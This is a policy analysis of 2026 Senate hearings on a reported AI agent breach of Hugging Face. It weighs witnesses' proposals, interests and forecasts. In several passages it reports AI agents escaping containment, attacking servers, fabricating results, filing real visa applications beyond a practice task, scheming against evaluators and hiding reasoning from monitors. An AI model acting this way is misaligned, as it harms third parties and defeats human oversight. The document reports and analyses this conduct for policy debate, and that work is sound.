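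Painter called for more public disclosure at the hearing, both about incidents and about the abilities of frontier models, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, The Decoder reports. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

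According to The Decoder, METR had already recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents going against what users wanted, escaping from tests or making up results. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute announced serious containment failures in the same few weeks as OpenAI. These other failures make it much less likely that the July breach was a fluke of one company's setup. But a count of incidents does not show how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside the companies knows how many times the agents ran without trouble.

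### What it was a warning of

The witnesses drew different lessons. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and was most concerned about scheming. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes scheming as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals while hiding their abilities and intentions. Hobbhahn compares a scheming model to an insider threat because it appears to help while working against its employer.

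Hobbhahn thought AI was becoming more capable faster than researchers were learning to align it. In May 2025, Anthropic's Claude could make the code for training a small model run about three times faster. By April 2026 it had raised that to 52 times. He also cited Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These are good measures of capability, at least on work that a company can score easily. He had no equally simple number for alignment, which was part of his complaint.

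Gaudette was worried about people who use AI to attack infrastructure. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though it was not necessarily creating new ones. His example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system directed an attacker toward the network that runs the plant. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

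A person directed the Monterrey attack, so it was not a case of rogue AI, and an ordinary precaution stopped it. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. He asked for updated legal authority for companies and government to share information about attacks, and for a clearer federal contact for operators under attack. These measures would help against both criminals using chatbots and escaped swarms of AI agents.

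### How a failure could go unnoticed

Kokotajlo went furthest beyond the incident. He began by saying that OpenAI and Anthropic want to automate AI research and that AI already writes almost all the code at such companies. He estimated about a 50% chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn told the hearing that fully automated AI researchers could arrive within two years.

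Kokotajlo expected that if the labs succeeded, swarms would be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, with hundreds of thousands of agents. Employees who now manage AI systems would become more like a board of directors, relying on explanations that the AI wrote. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is better evidence than a prediction because Selsam is describing his own habits at a frontier lab, though he is only one researcher.

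Kokotajlo argued that tests of alignment are becoming less informative. AI systems increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them, so good behavior in a test may soon reveal almost nothing about behavior elsewhere. He also thought people were losing the ability to follow a model's thinking by reading its "chain of thought", the text it writes while working through a problem. And systems that are very good at hacking could erase the evidence of what they had done.

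Senator Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far away AI was from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months", Hobbhahn said. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. Developers could train other models to translate it, but he called that "a very brittle solution".

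Kokotajlo concluded that if agents again knowingly acted outside their task, but were far more capable, people might not notice until it was too late. The most troubling evidence for this from July is that the models had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, so their developer had checked for the problem without finding it.

The rest of the incident supports his argument less well. Hugging Face did notice the attack, and investigators could partly reconstruct it from the agents' chains of thought, several of which Redwood Research quotes. In July, people could still read AI reasoning well enough to explain a failure afterwards, though this had not prevented it. Kokotajlo fears losing that ability, and no incident can show how soon that will happen. Known incidents also can't show how many others went unnoticed. Andy Kim of New Jersey,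 the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had a related but simpler worry, that companies may never report many of the incidents they do find.

### Cutting the computing power for AI research

The first of Kokotajlo's two requests was for much more transparency. According to LaCasse, he wanted Congress to require developers to disclose to third parties their incident logs, how they divide computing power between improving AI and researching alignment and control, and information that would help outsiders measure and predict improvements in AI.

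His second request was more radical. He told senators that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing this share to, for example, 10%. The freed computing power, about 40% of each company's total, could go to safety research, useful products or lower prices.

The cut would probably not slow progress by four-fifths. A lab would presumably give up its least promising experiments first, and better algorithms would let it do more with what remained. The limit also applies to a share of the lab's total computing power, which keeps growing. If the total doubled every year, 10% of it would equal the amount originally used for research after a little over two years. If it tripled every year, that would take about eighteen months. A fixed percentage would therefore not hold AI research at a constant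 level, but the delay could still be valuable, because the lab would have only a fifth of the research computing power it would otherwise have had.

Kokotajlo said in his spoken statement that the US government should intervene, but he did not name an agency, a deadline or a penalty. A 10% limit would also require a definition of AI research and development. Training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and an agent that writes code for a lab's own engineers is arguably both a product and a research tool. A company under the limit would have a strong incentive to classify such work as something else. The disclosures in his first request would give a regulator figures to start from, but independent auditors would need enough access to check them.

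Kokotajlo did offer a way to judge the result. Leading figures in the industry, including Amodei and Altman, had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most advanced AI. He said that if they meant it, the trend lines of progress toward automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards. That is a sensible test, provided that someone other than the companies measures the progress. Anthropic's 26% figure is the kind of measure he would need, but it came from Anthropic itself. According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo also expected the cut to slow Chinese AI indirectly, which would partly answer senators who feared giving up the American lead.

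### Who should pay

Hawley was more interested in liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, and asked why that should not be the rule for AI as it is elsewhere in American law. Taken literally, this is strict liability, under which whoever is responsible for a harm pays for it even if they were careful. Under the more common standard of negligence, the victim has to show a lack of reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it generally means someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

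Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability, but Roll Call quotes him referring to companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way", and the bill he had announced the day before would apply to reckless design. A victim would have a much easier case under strict liability than under the bill. The difference might not have mattered to Hawley here, since he had already called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" because the company did not act more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue.

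Ohm proposed strict liability only for serious physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. For other harm, he started from existing law. Victims might sue for negligence or under product-liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for being flexible enough to cover new situations.

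The difficulty is greater with criminal law. Hacking statutes usually depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI's engineers had not directed the agents at Hugging Face. Ohm suggested amending the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The act already allows some private lawsuits, but only over violations of the act, which raises the same question of intent.

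There are good reasons to apply strict liability, rather than negligence, to the gravest harms. A hospital patient whose care an AI agent disrupted could not easily find out what precautions a lab had taken, let alone prove them inadequate. In an earlier statement published by Schumer's office, Arnold argued that responsibility should fall on those best able to protect and compensate victims, and pointed out that Congress had already created strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to run fewer dangerous tests, whereas under a negligence rule a careful company doesn't have to pay for accidents, however many tests it runs.

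The main objection is that a developer could have to pay for harm it had no reasonable way to prevent. This seems more acceptable for a few very large companies than for a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model, but Ohm's proposal would cover deployers as well as developers.

Ohm's version would probably not have applied to the July breach. Nobody reported a physical injury, and OpenAI could have argued strongly that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. Hawley's simple rule would have covered any damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least in some circumstances, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

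Even a good liability law may work too slowly. Courts act after someone has been harmed, and a contested case can take years, during which a lab might release several new generations of models. Ohm himself expected "a lot of confusing case law" in the meantime. A company that believes it is racing toward the most valuable technology in history might also accept the risk of a judgment in order to compete. If Kokotajlo is right that a serious failure could go unnoticed, there might be nobody to bring a suit, and damages would not remedy an irreversible loss of control.

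Supporters of liability can reply that it changes behavior before any trial. A company that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to improve its containment now, and an insurer may insist on it. Plaintiffs also don't have to wait for Congress to act. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios that with Washington in "complete political gridlock", lawyers like him could act almost as private attorneys general. Some plaintiffs seek court orders rather than money. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

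This reply is convincing for harms that a company could pay for and that victims would notice. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because no company can be made to pay more than it has. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers the limits of several approaches to AI agents and calls for research into combining them. Disclosure rules would complement liability, since victims cannot sue over incidents they never hear about. Without such rules, liability could make companies more secretive, because plaintiffs could use an honest incident report as evidence.

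### Hawley, his colleagues and an absent witness

Hawley was an exception among the Republicans. He said he was unsure AI would cause human extinction but was deeply worried about cyberattacks. He was also angry that companies were asking for an exemption from antitrust law, which they said they needed to cooperate on safety. "No, to them colluding any further", he said. If companies cannot agree among themselves to slow down, the government would have to make them. Kokotajlo proposed roughly that, while Hawley emphasized making the companies pay.

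The other Republicans mostly stayed closer to President Trump's opposition to heavy regulation. Rick Scott of Florida said the country had to "continue to be competitive with AI", and Joni Ernst of Iowa spoke about its military and law enforcement uses and the fears it raised. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud and harm to children. She also asked about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting, so at least one Republican besides Hawley was interested in some kind of rules.

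Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. The day before, AI executives had met privately with Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson and signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Kim said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments, which might be "just empty declarations". Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the 2023 hearings, urged support for another of Hawley's bills, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Gary Peters of Michigan was torn over how safeguards might affect the American position against China, a concern that Gallego thought his colleagues were exaggerating.

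Altman did not attend. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received Hawley's invitation only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. The company said it was "deeply engaged with Congress" and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. That was short notice for a chief executive to appear, though OpenAI could presumably have offered someone else. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported that Hawley had also sent Altman 16 written questions, with answers due the day after the hearing.

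Because Altman was absent, nobody from OpenAI had to explain under oath why the company had not stopped the agents sooner. Senators heard about the breach mainly from Painter, whose organization had seen only what OpenAI allowed. OpenAI may have addressed the same issues in the dozens of private meetings, but the public cannot compare what the company said there with its published report.

### Requests compared with July 2023

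The witnesses of July 2023 asked Congress to prepare for a danger nobody had yet seen, and they mostly proposed institutions. In 2026 the witnesses could propose remedies for particular failures. The table compares what the two groups requested on the same subjects.

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compulsory tests during training and before release, some by third parties (Amodei) | Independent researchers inside the lab throughout development, with employee-level access (Hobbhahn) |
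| Monitoring | A compulsory shutdown mechanism (Russell) | Monitoring during training, testing and deployment; reasoning that people can read (Hobbhahn) |
| Incidents | None from the witnesses; Blumenthal suggested a duty to report | Incident logs for third parties (Kokotajlo); more public disclosure (Painter) |
| Computing power | Registration of AI trained with more than a set amount (Bengio) | A cut in the share spent on AI research, from about half to perhaps 10% (Kokotajlo) |
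| Liability | Some liability for companies that release models openly (Russell) | Strict liability for the gravest harms; a right to sue over attacks by AI agents (Ohm) |
| Responsible body | A new agency (Russell and Bengio); NIST to oversee testing (Amodei) | The federal government, with no agency named (Kokotajlo); a clearer federal contact during attacks (Gaudette) |

The later requests are more specific about what a company would have to do, though Russell and Bengio had been clearer about who would enforce it. A senator's staff could start drafting Ohm's change to the hacking law fairly quickly, but Kokotajlo's limit on computing power would first need definitions, a regulator and a way to check compliance.

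The Hugging Face incident made the case for Hobbhahn's main request, evaluators who work inside AI companies, more concrete. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while a company is still using it internally, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator inside the company can examine those procedures as well as the model.

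Frontier labs had already promised in September to give outside evaluators this kind of access, and Hobbhahn wanted Congress to consider requiring it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the promise may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or money, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo was preparing to conduct such evaluations itself, so it had a stake in the request as well as expertise.

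Incident disclosure advanced fastest after the hearing, though through the executive branch. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a new White House task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Hoefer does not connect the task force's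 order to the Senate testimony.

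## How far the witnesses can be trusted: interests, expertise and forecasts

Members of Congress can doubt a witness on AI because the witness may gain something if Congress believes the testimony, may know AI well but not law or policy, or may have a poor record as a forecaster. These doubts apply to different parts of the testimony. For example, a chief executive can describe a model accurately while seeking a rule that would be profitable. A professor with nothing to gain can still propose a law that would not work.

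### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage. Even strict rules can serve this purpose. A license or a long series of required tests may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the large one can spread that cost over many more customers. The head of a large lab might therefore welcome a burden that keeps rivals out.

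Critics also suspect that warnings are a form of advertising, since a product that could threaten humanity must be impressive. The title of the New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* hints at this. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that their finances might explain the talk of a slowdown better than concern about safety does.

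The charge of regulatory capture fits Altman's May 2023 testimony well. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Senator Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman's first was a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job", and offered to send recommendations of people who were qualified. An agency staffed from those recommendations would start out fairly close to OpenAI.

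Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, and in his written statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee he described binding limits on what its investors and employees could earn. His lack of equity removes one motive, but a chief executive without shares still has power and a reputation to protect. He had a better answer about who would need a license, telling Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that he did not want to stop startups, open-source developers or individual researchers. He said the government could set the threshold by computing power, but he preferred to set it by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

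Under that design, a new company would not need a license until it approached the frontier. The license would then become a barrier just as the company began to threaten OpenAI, so the exemption answers only part of the charge.

People with much less to gain than Altman also supported a new AI agency. Gary Marcus called OpenAI "largely beholden to Microsoft" at that hearing but agreed with Altman about an agency. Russell and Bengio, both professors, supported an agency and licensing two months later. IBM opposed a new agency even though it is a large incumbent. A proposal can benefit both the public and OpenAI, and Altman's motives matter less when independent scientists support it.

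### Amodei's public requests and the private objections

In July 2023, Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing. Amodei said that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mostly about hardware, because the investment came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing.

Anthropic could still gain from compulsory testing. If it already runs expensive tests that competitors skip, a law would raise their costs more than its own. The same suspicion applied in November 2026, when Amodei published an essay asking for federal rules on all frontier developers. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that he noted Anthropic had voluntarily adopted some of the measures, and that the proposals were received coolly outside his company. But someone who sincerely believed in a safety measure would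 also adopt it early and want others to follow, so the pattern doesn't reveal his motive.

Statements against a witness's interest are more informative. Amodei wrote in 2023 that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, which would slow Anthropic too. In June 2025 he opposed a Republican proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (The Hill, *Anthropic CEO*). The proposal would have spared his company a good deal of regulation.

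In October 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Trump administration to ask how companies had influenced its testing rules, according to *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑"大厂"影响特朗普AI政策*, an article by 李丹 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In May a White House office had drafted a plan for a compulsory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users. The plan would have let the government block a model it considered too risky. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the administration then made the system voluntary and narrower.

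If those reports are right, Anthropic's leaders resisted in private something close to what Amodei had requested in public. They may have accepted compulsory tests and objected only to the details, since 135 days is a long time for companies that release new models every few months. The senators asked for the drafts and the companies' communications with officials. Those documents would test the capture charge much better than anything an executive says at a hearing, because they would show what each company asked for in private.

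Lab leaders may also find it easy to request rules that apply mainly to other companies. In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress about biological weapons, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. The signers wanted a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. That may well be good policy, but the companies that sell the DNA, not the labs, would do most of the work.

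### Altman's change of position

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Fortune (2025), he now stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, and most of the senators were friendly. He said that requiring government approval before a company could release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* contrasts this with the licensing agency that had been his "number one" recommendation two years earlier. A license that an agency can refuse is a form of prior approval, so the two statements are hard to reconcile.

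The audience had also changed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, disliked even testing regimes and called government guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Tech Policy Press reported that the other executives at the hearing also wanted a hands-off approach. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose main guess was that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes".

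Altman's reversal on licensing counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, because if OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep rivals out, it would have had good reason to keep asking for it. Licensing may have become less useful for that purpose because several rivals were by then large enough to get a license themselves. Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind as Chinese models improved. Whichever explanation is right, senators could not treat his policy advice in either year as a settled view that he would defend to an unsympathetic committee.

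A request deserves more weight if the witness repeats it to audiences that don't want to hear it. By that standard, Amodei's requests deserve more weight than Altman's, because Amodei asked for binding rules under both Biden and Trump. However, Anthropic's other witnesses softened the request in 2025.

### Senator Moreno's letter

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Amodei of nearly the opposite of advertising. On 5 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he wrote to Amodei to object to an "alarmist approach" to AI, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). Moreno said he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to "invest their hard-earned savings" in Anthropic while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He noted that investors were discussing a valuation of almost $2 trillion,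 about 42 times the company's revenue.

Moreno took some of his examples from Anthropic's staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned in September and said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei had told CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on, and had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Moreno concluded that Amodei's instinct was "to wreak havoc" on public discussion. He wanted Amodei to say more about how AI could improve lives and strengthen national security.

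Someone can consistently believe that a company is a good investment and that its technology might be catastrophic. Amodei's figure leaves a 75% chance that things do not go really badly, and a company selling shares has to tell buyers about serious risks. Whether anyone should build a product with those odds is a harder question. Moreno was mainly asking Amodei to change his emphasis, and did not try to show that the estimates were wrong.

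The letter also makes it somewhat less likely that the warnings are a sales pitch, because at least one senator thought they should deter buyers. Toner had quoted Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% to the Senate in 2024, so Amodei did not invent it for the share sale. However, Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay, according to Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*. One day of trading can't establish why investors bought, but the warnings evidently did not deter all of them.

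### Former employees, safety groups and their funders

Former employees often lost money, or risked losing it, by speaking. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Kokotajlo told senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely. People leaving OpenAI before May 2024 also faced the exit agreements that Saunders described. Their willingness to accept these losses and risks is good evidence that they believed what they said, but not that they were right. The size of the sacrifice also varies. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have had much equity to lose. Former employees can also acquire new interests, such as an organization that needs donations or a reputation as a forecaster.

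Critics object more broadly to how AI safety groups are funded. A few wealthy donors who worry about catastrophic AI pay for much of the research, for advocacy groups and for some of the policy staff who advise Congress. A senator might hear from a researcher, an advocate and an adviser who all seem independent but owe their jobs to the same donors. The donors don't need to tell anyone what to say, because they can fund people who already agree with them.

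The concern about who gets heard is fair, because the July 2023 panel included nobody who doubted the forecasts, and a witness list does not show who funds a witness's nonprofit. But committee chairs choose most of the witnesses and can invite critics. The labs have far more money than the safety groups, and they have access too. Semafor reported that in September 2026 both labs and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on a draft AI bill that the public had not seen. A witness's funding is also no reason to dismiss a claim that others can check, such as METR's count of the agents in the July breach. Committees could reduce the remaining doubt by asking every witness to name their main funders in writing.

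Bengio offered another answer in 2023, when Klobuchar asked about access to company data. He said that many academic researchers have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect if they want to continue their careers, but he admitted that this was imperfect. Researchers' concern for their reputations is probably a better check on their factual claims than on their forecasts about the 2030s.

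### What technical witnesses know about law

The technical witnesses often acknowledged the limits of their knowledge. At the May 2023 hearing Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked Altman whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI under existing law. "That is beyond my area of legal expertise", Altman said. He gave similar answers about privacy law and military drones. Marcus said that the politics of an international agency were "over my pay grade". In July Russell told Blackburn that he was not an expert on copyright and suggested that the committee invite his Berkeley colleague Pamela Samuelson.

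The witnesses were less reliable when they spoke outside their expertise. Russell told Blackburn that, as he understood it, calling people on the national Do Not Call list was a federal crime, and he estimated that companies committed hundreds of billions of these crimes a year, or possibly a trillion. Violations of the list ordinarily bring civil penalties, not prosecution. Blackburn then asked whether existing law was insufficient for AI, and Russell said it was. He may be right, but his example was poor support for that view, and no lawyer was on the panel to correct him.

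Three years after Graham's question, the law professor Paul Ohm gave the Senate a detailed answer. He set out which existing law might apply, which statute Congress could amend and which harms should bring strict liability. Altman's licensing proposal had none of this detail. When Ossoff asked which capabilities should trigger a license, Altman offered to follow up later, then gave two examples "in the spirit of just opining". Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine what a licensing scheme for something so vast would look like.

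Technical witnesses were more precise about what to test. Altman suggested checking whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, a test specific enough for a company to start work on the next day. Marcus wanted a review before a developer released a product to 100 million people. Amodei said regulators would need to change their tests as they learned, as investigators did with early aircraft, but he said of the legal design, "I don't know the best way to do that".

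Precision also exposes a proposal's weaknesses. Because Ohm specified which harms would bring strict liability, a reader can work out that his rule would probably not have covered the July breach. A reader can't check the coverage of a license that applies above "a certain scale" in this way. Committees would probably learn the most from panels that mix the two kinds of expert, as Hawley's did in September 2026 by seating a law professor beside people who study AI models.

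### How the forecasts have done

The table lists the clearest forecasts about AI's abilities and dangers in the testimony from 2023 to 2026.

| Witness and date | Wording | Deadline | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023, on biology | "a substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" in "2 to 3 years" | July 2026; he told senators to "target 2025, 2026" | AI gave novices no significant help in a laboratory trial; Anthropic treats a 2026 model as reaching its threshold for known weapons | Mixed; only partly scorable |
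| Amodei, July 2023, on autonomous AI | Further off than biology, but maybe not "a whole lot more than that" | None exact; after mid-2026 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 | Early signs on time; too vague to score |
| Amodei, July 2023, on testing | "probably it will happen, at least once" that tests pass an unsafe system | None | The agents in the July attack had reasonable-looking alignment scores | Correct |
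| Marcus, May 2023 | AGI in "maybe let's say it's 50 years" | 2073 | Rapid progress | Not yet scorable |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI possible "within a few years or decades" | None | Rapid progress | Too broad to score |
| Saunders, September 2024 | "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years" | September 2027 | By Kokotajlo's account, AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI | Not yet scorable |
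| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | "about 50% chance by end of 2028" of automating AI research | End of 2028 | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's figure | Not yet scorable |

Amodei's biology forecast is the only one with a firm deadline that has passed, and even that is difficult to judge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This counts against Amodei, who feared that many more people would be able to carry out an attack. But the trial used models from mid-2025, about two years after he testified, and he had allowed up to three years.

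Anthropic's own judgments in 2026 give more support to its chief executive's forecast. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Because he runs the company, these judgments are not independent confirmation. In their June letter, the lab leaders still called it only "a real possibility" that the barriers of knowledge would meaningfully erode.

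In August, Senator Bernie Sanders cited a study in *Science* and wrote to three AI chief executives that AI had been used to create new viruses for the first time, Common Dreams reported. Scientists did that research, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the same. The lack of an AI-assisted attack doesn't refute Amodei either, because he predicted a risk rather than an attack, and only if nobody added safeguards. Labs have since added them.

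Forecasts about AGI are also hard to compare because witnesses mean different things by it. Altman called it "a weakly defined term" in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025). Saunders meant a system that could do most economically valuable work better than people, according to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. Russell's 2023 definition was stricter, requiring machines to match or exceed people in every relevant dimension. A system could prove Saunders right in September 2027 without meeting Russell's definition. Kokotajlo avoided some of this ambiguity by forecasting something narrower, the automation of AI research, though people will still disagree about how much human involvement that allows.

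Saunders also hedged his forecast so heavily that it can hardly be proved wrong. Even if AGI has not arrived by September 2027, its arrival by then may still have been "plausible" in 2024. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's new o1 system had gone from failing to qualify for a programming contest to winning a gold medal, which was a sign of rapid progress, but on only one kind of task.

Probabilities are easier to score, but judging a forecaster takes many of them. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Kokotajlo's 50% will score 0.25 whatever happens by the end of 2028, so that result alone will be almost no evidence of his skill. Saunders also gave at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about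 three years. Taken as exactly 10%, that forecast would score 0.01 if no such thing happened and 0.81 if it did. A witness needs dozens of such forecasts before the average means much, and most have given Congress one or two.

Some warnings without dates have held up well. In May 2023 Marcus, who thought AGI was a long way off, said that Auto-GPT "frightens me". This was an early tool that let a chatbot use the internet and act by itself, and he expected it to create security problems. Amodei told senators in July that such systems were not yet very effective but might be "a taste of the future". Three years later AI agents broke into another company's servers on their own. But it is easy to pick out successes like these afterwards. The July 2023 witnesses also warned at length about disinformation in the 2024 election but never said how much damage they expected, so nobody can fairly judge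 those warnings right or wrong.

### Do extreme predictions damage credibility?

After Coxon's resignation, a senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member also thought it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth if a new select committee could do that work. The member may well be choosing a committee's witnesses from January 2027.

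Dozens of other members, most of them Democrats, instead called for urgent action that week, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Sanders took the source of the warnings as a reason to believe them. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Cruz, who had mocked testing regimes in 2025, said he was working on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Work on that bill began before the warnings. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to Rozen.

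Coxon's most alarming sentence was also mainly a claim about other people. He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that they took the danger of extinction seriously. The anonymous member could reasonably think these researchers were wrong about the future without thinking Coxon had misreported them.

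The record so far gives little reason to dismiss witnesses only because they sound extreme. None of the forecasts in the table has clearly failed, and a senator who ignored Bengio and Amodei on AI that acts on its own would have been less prepared for the events of July 2026. But most of the forecasts are not yet due or are too vague to be proved wrong, and a correct forecast of a break-in is only weak evidence that a forecast of extinction is right. It makes sense to ask such witnesses what they expect to see in the next year or two if they are right, and to record their answers.

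## How changing the agenda differs from building a record

A witness can be honest, expert and right and still have no effect on Congress. A hearing can also matter without leading to a law. It can have four effects:

1. **It informs members.** A member learns something and acts differently because of it.
2. **It puts a matter on the agenda.** Members with power over a chamber or committee start spending time on it, which shows in bills, markups and votes. Calls for action from members who cannot schedule anything do not count.
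3. **It shapes a bill.** Drafters add, remove or reword a provision because of what a witness said.
4. **It builds a record that others use.** Another committee, a court, a journalist or a later Congress draws on the testimony.

Sometimes a hearing has none of these effects and only gets committee members publicity. According to *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024), much of the coverage of a January 2024 Senate hearing with social media executives was about remarks such as Lindsey Graham telling Mark Zuckerberg that he had "blood on [his] hands". The hearing may still have informed someone or left a useful transcript.

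### Who testifies, and what they offer

Political scientists have mostly studied hearings through large collections of witness lists and transcripts, nearly all from before the current wave of AI testimony. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers the affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. A quarter of the witnesses were government officials, about 9% came from corporations, and about 8% came from think tanks and universities.

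The three researchers compared what witnesses offered by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words and ordinary citizens used one of the lowest, but the gap is modest. In a typical testimony of about 1,900 words, an official used around 32 more analytical words than a citizen. The count also measures how witnesses talk, not whether they are right, so Amodei's extrapolation about biological weapons would presumably have scored well whether or not it came true.

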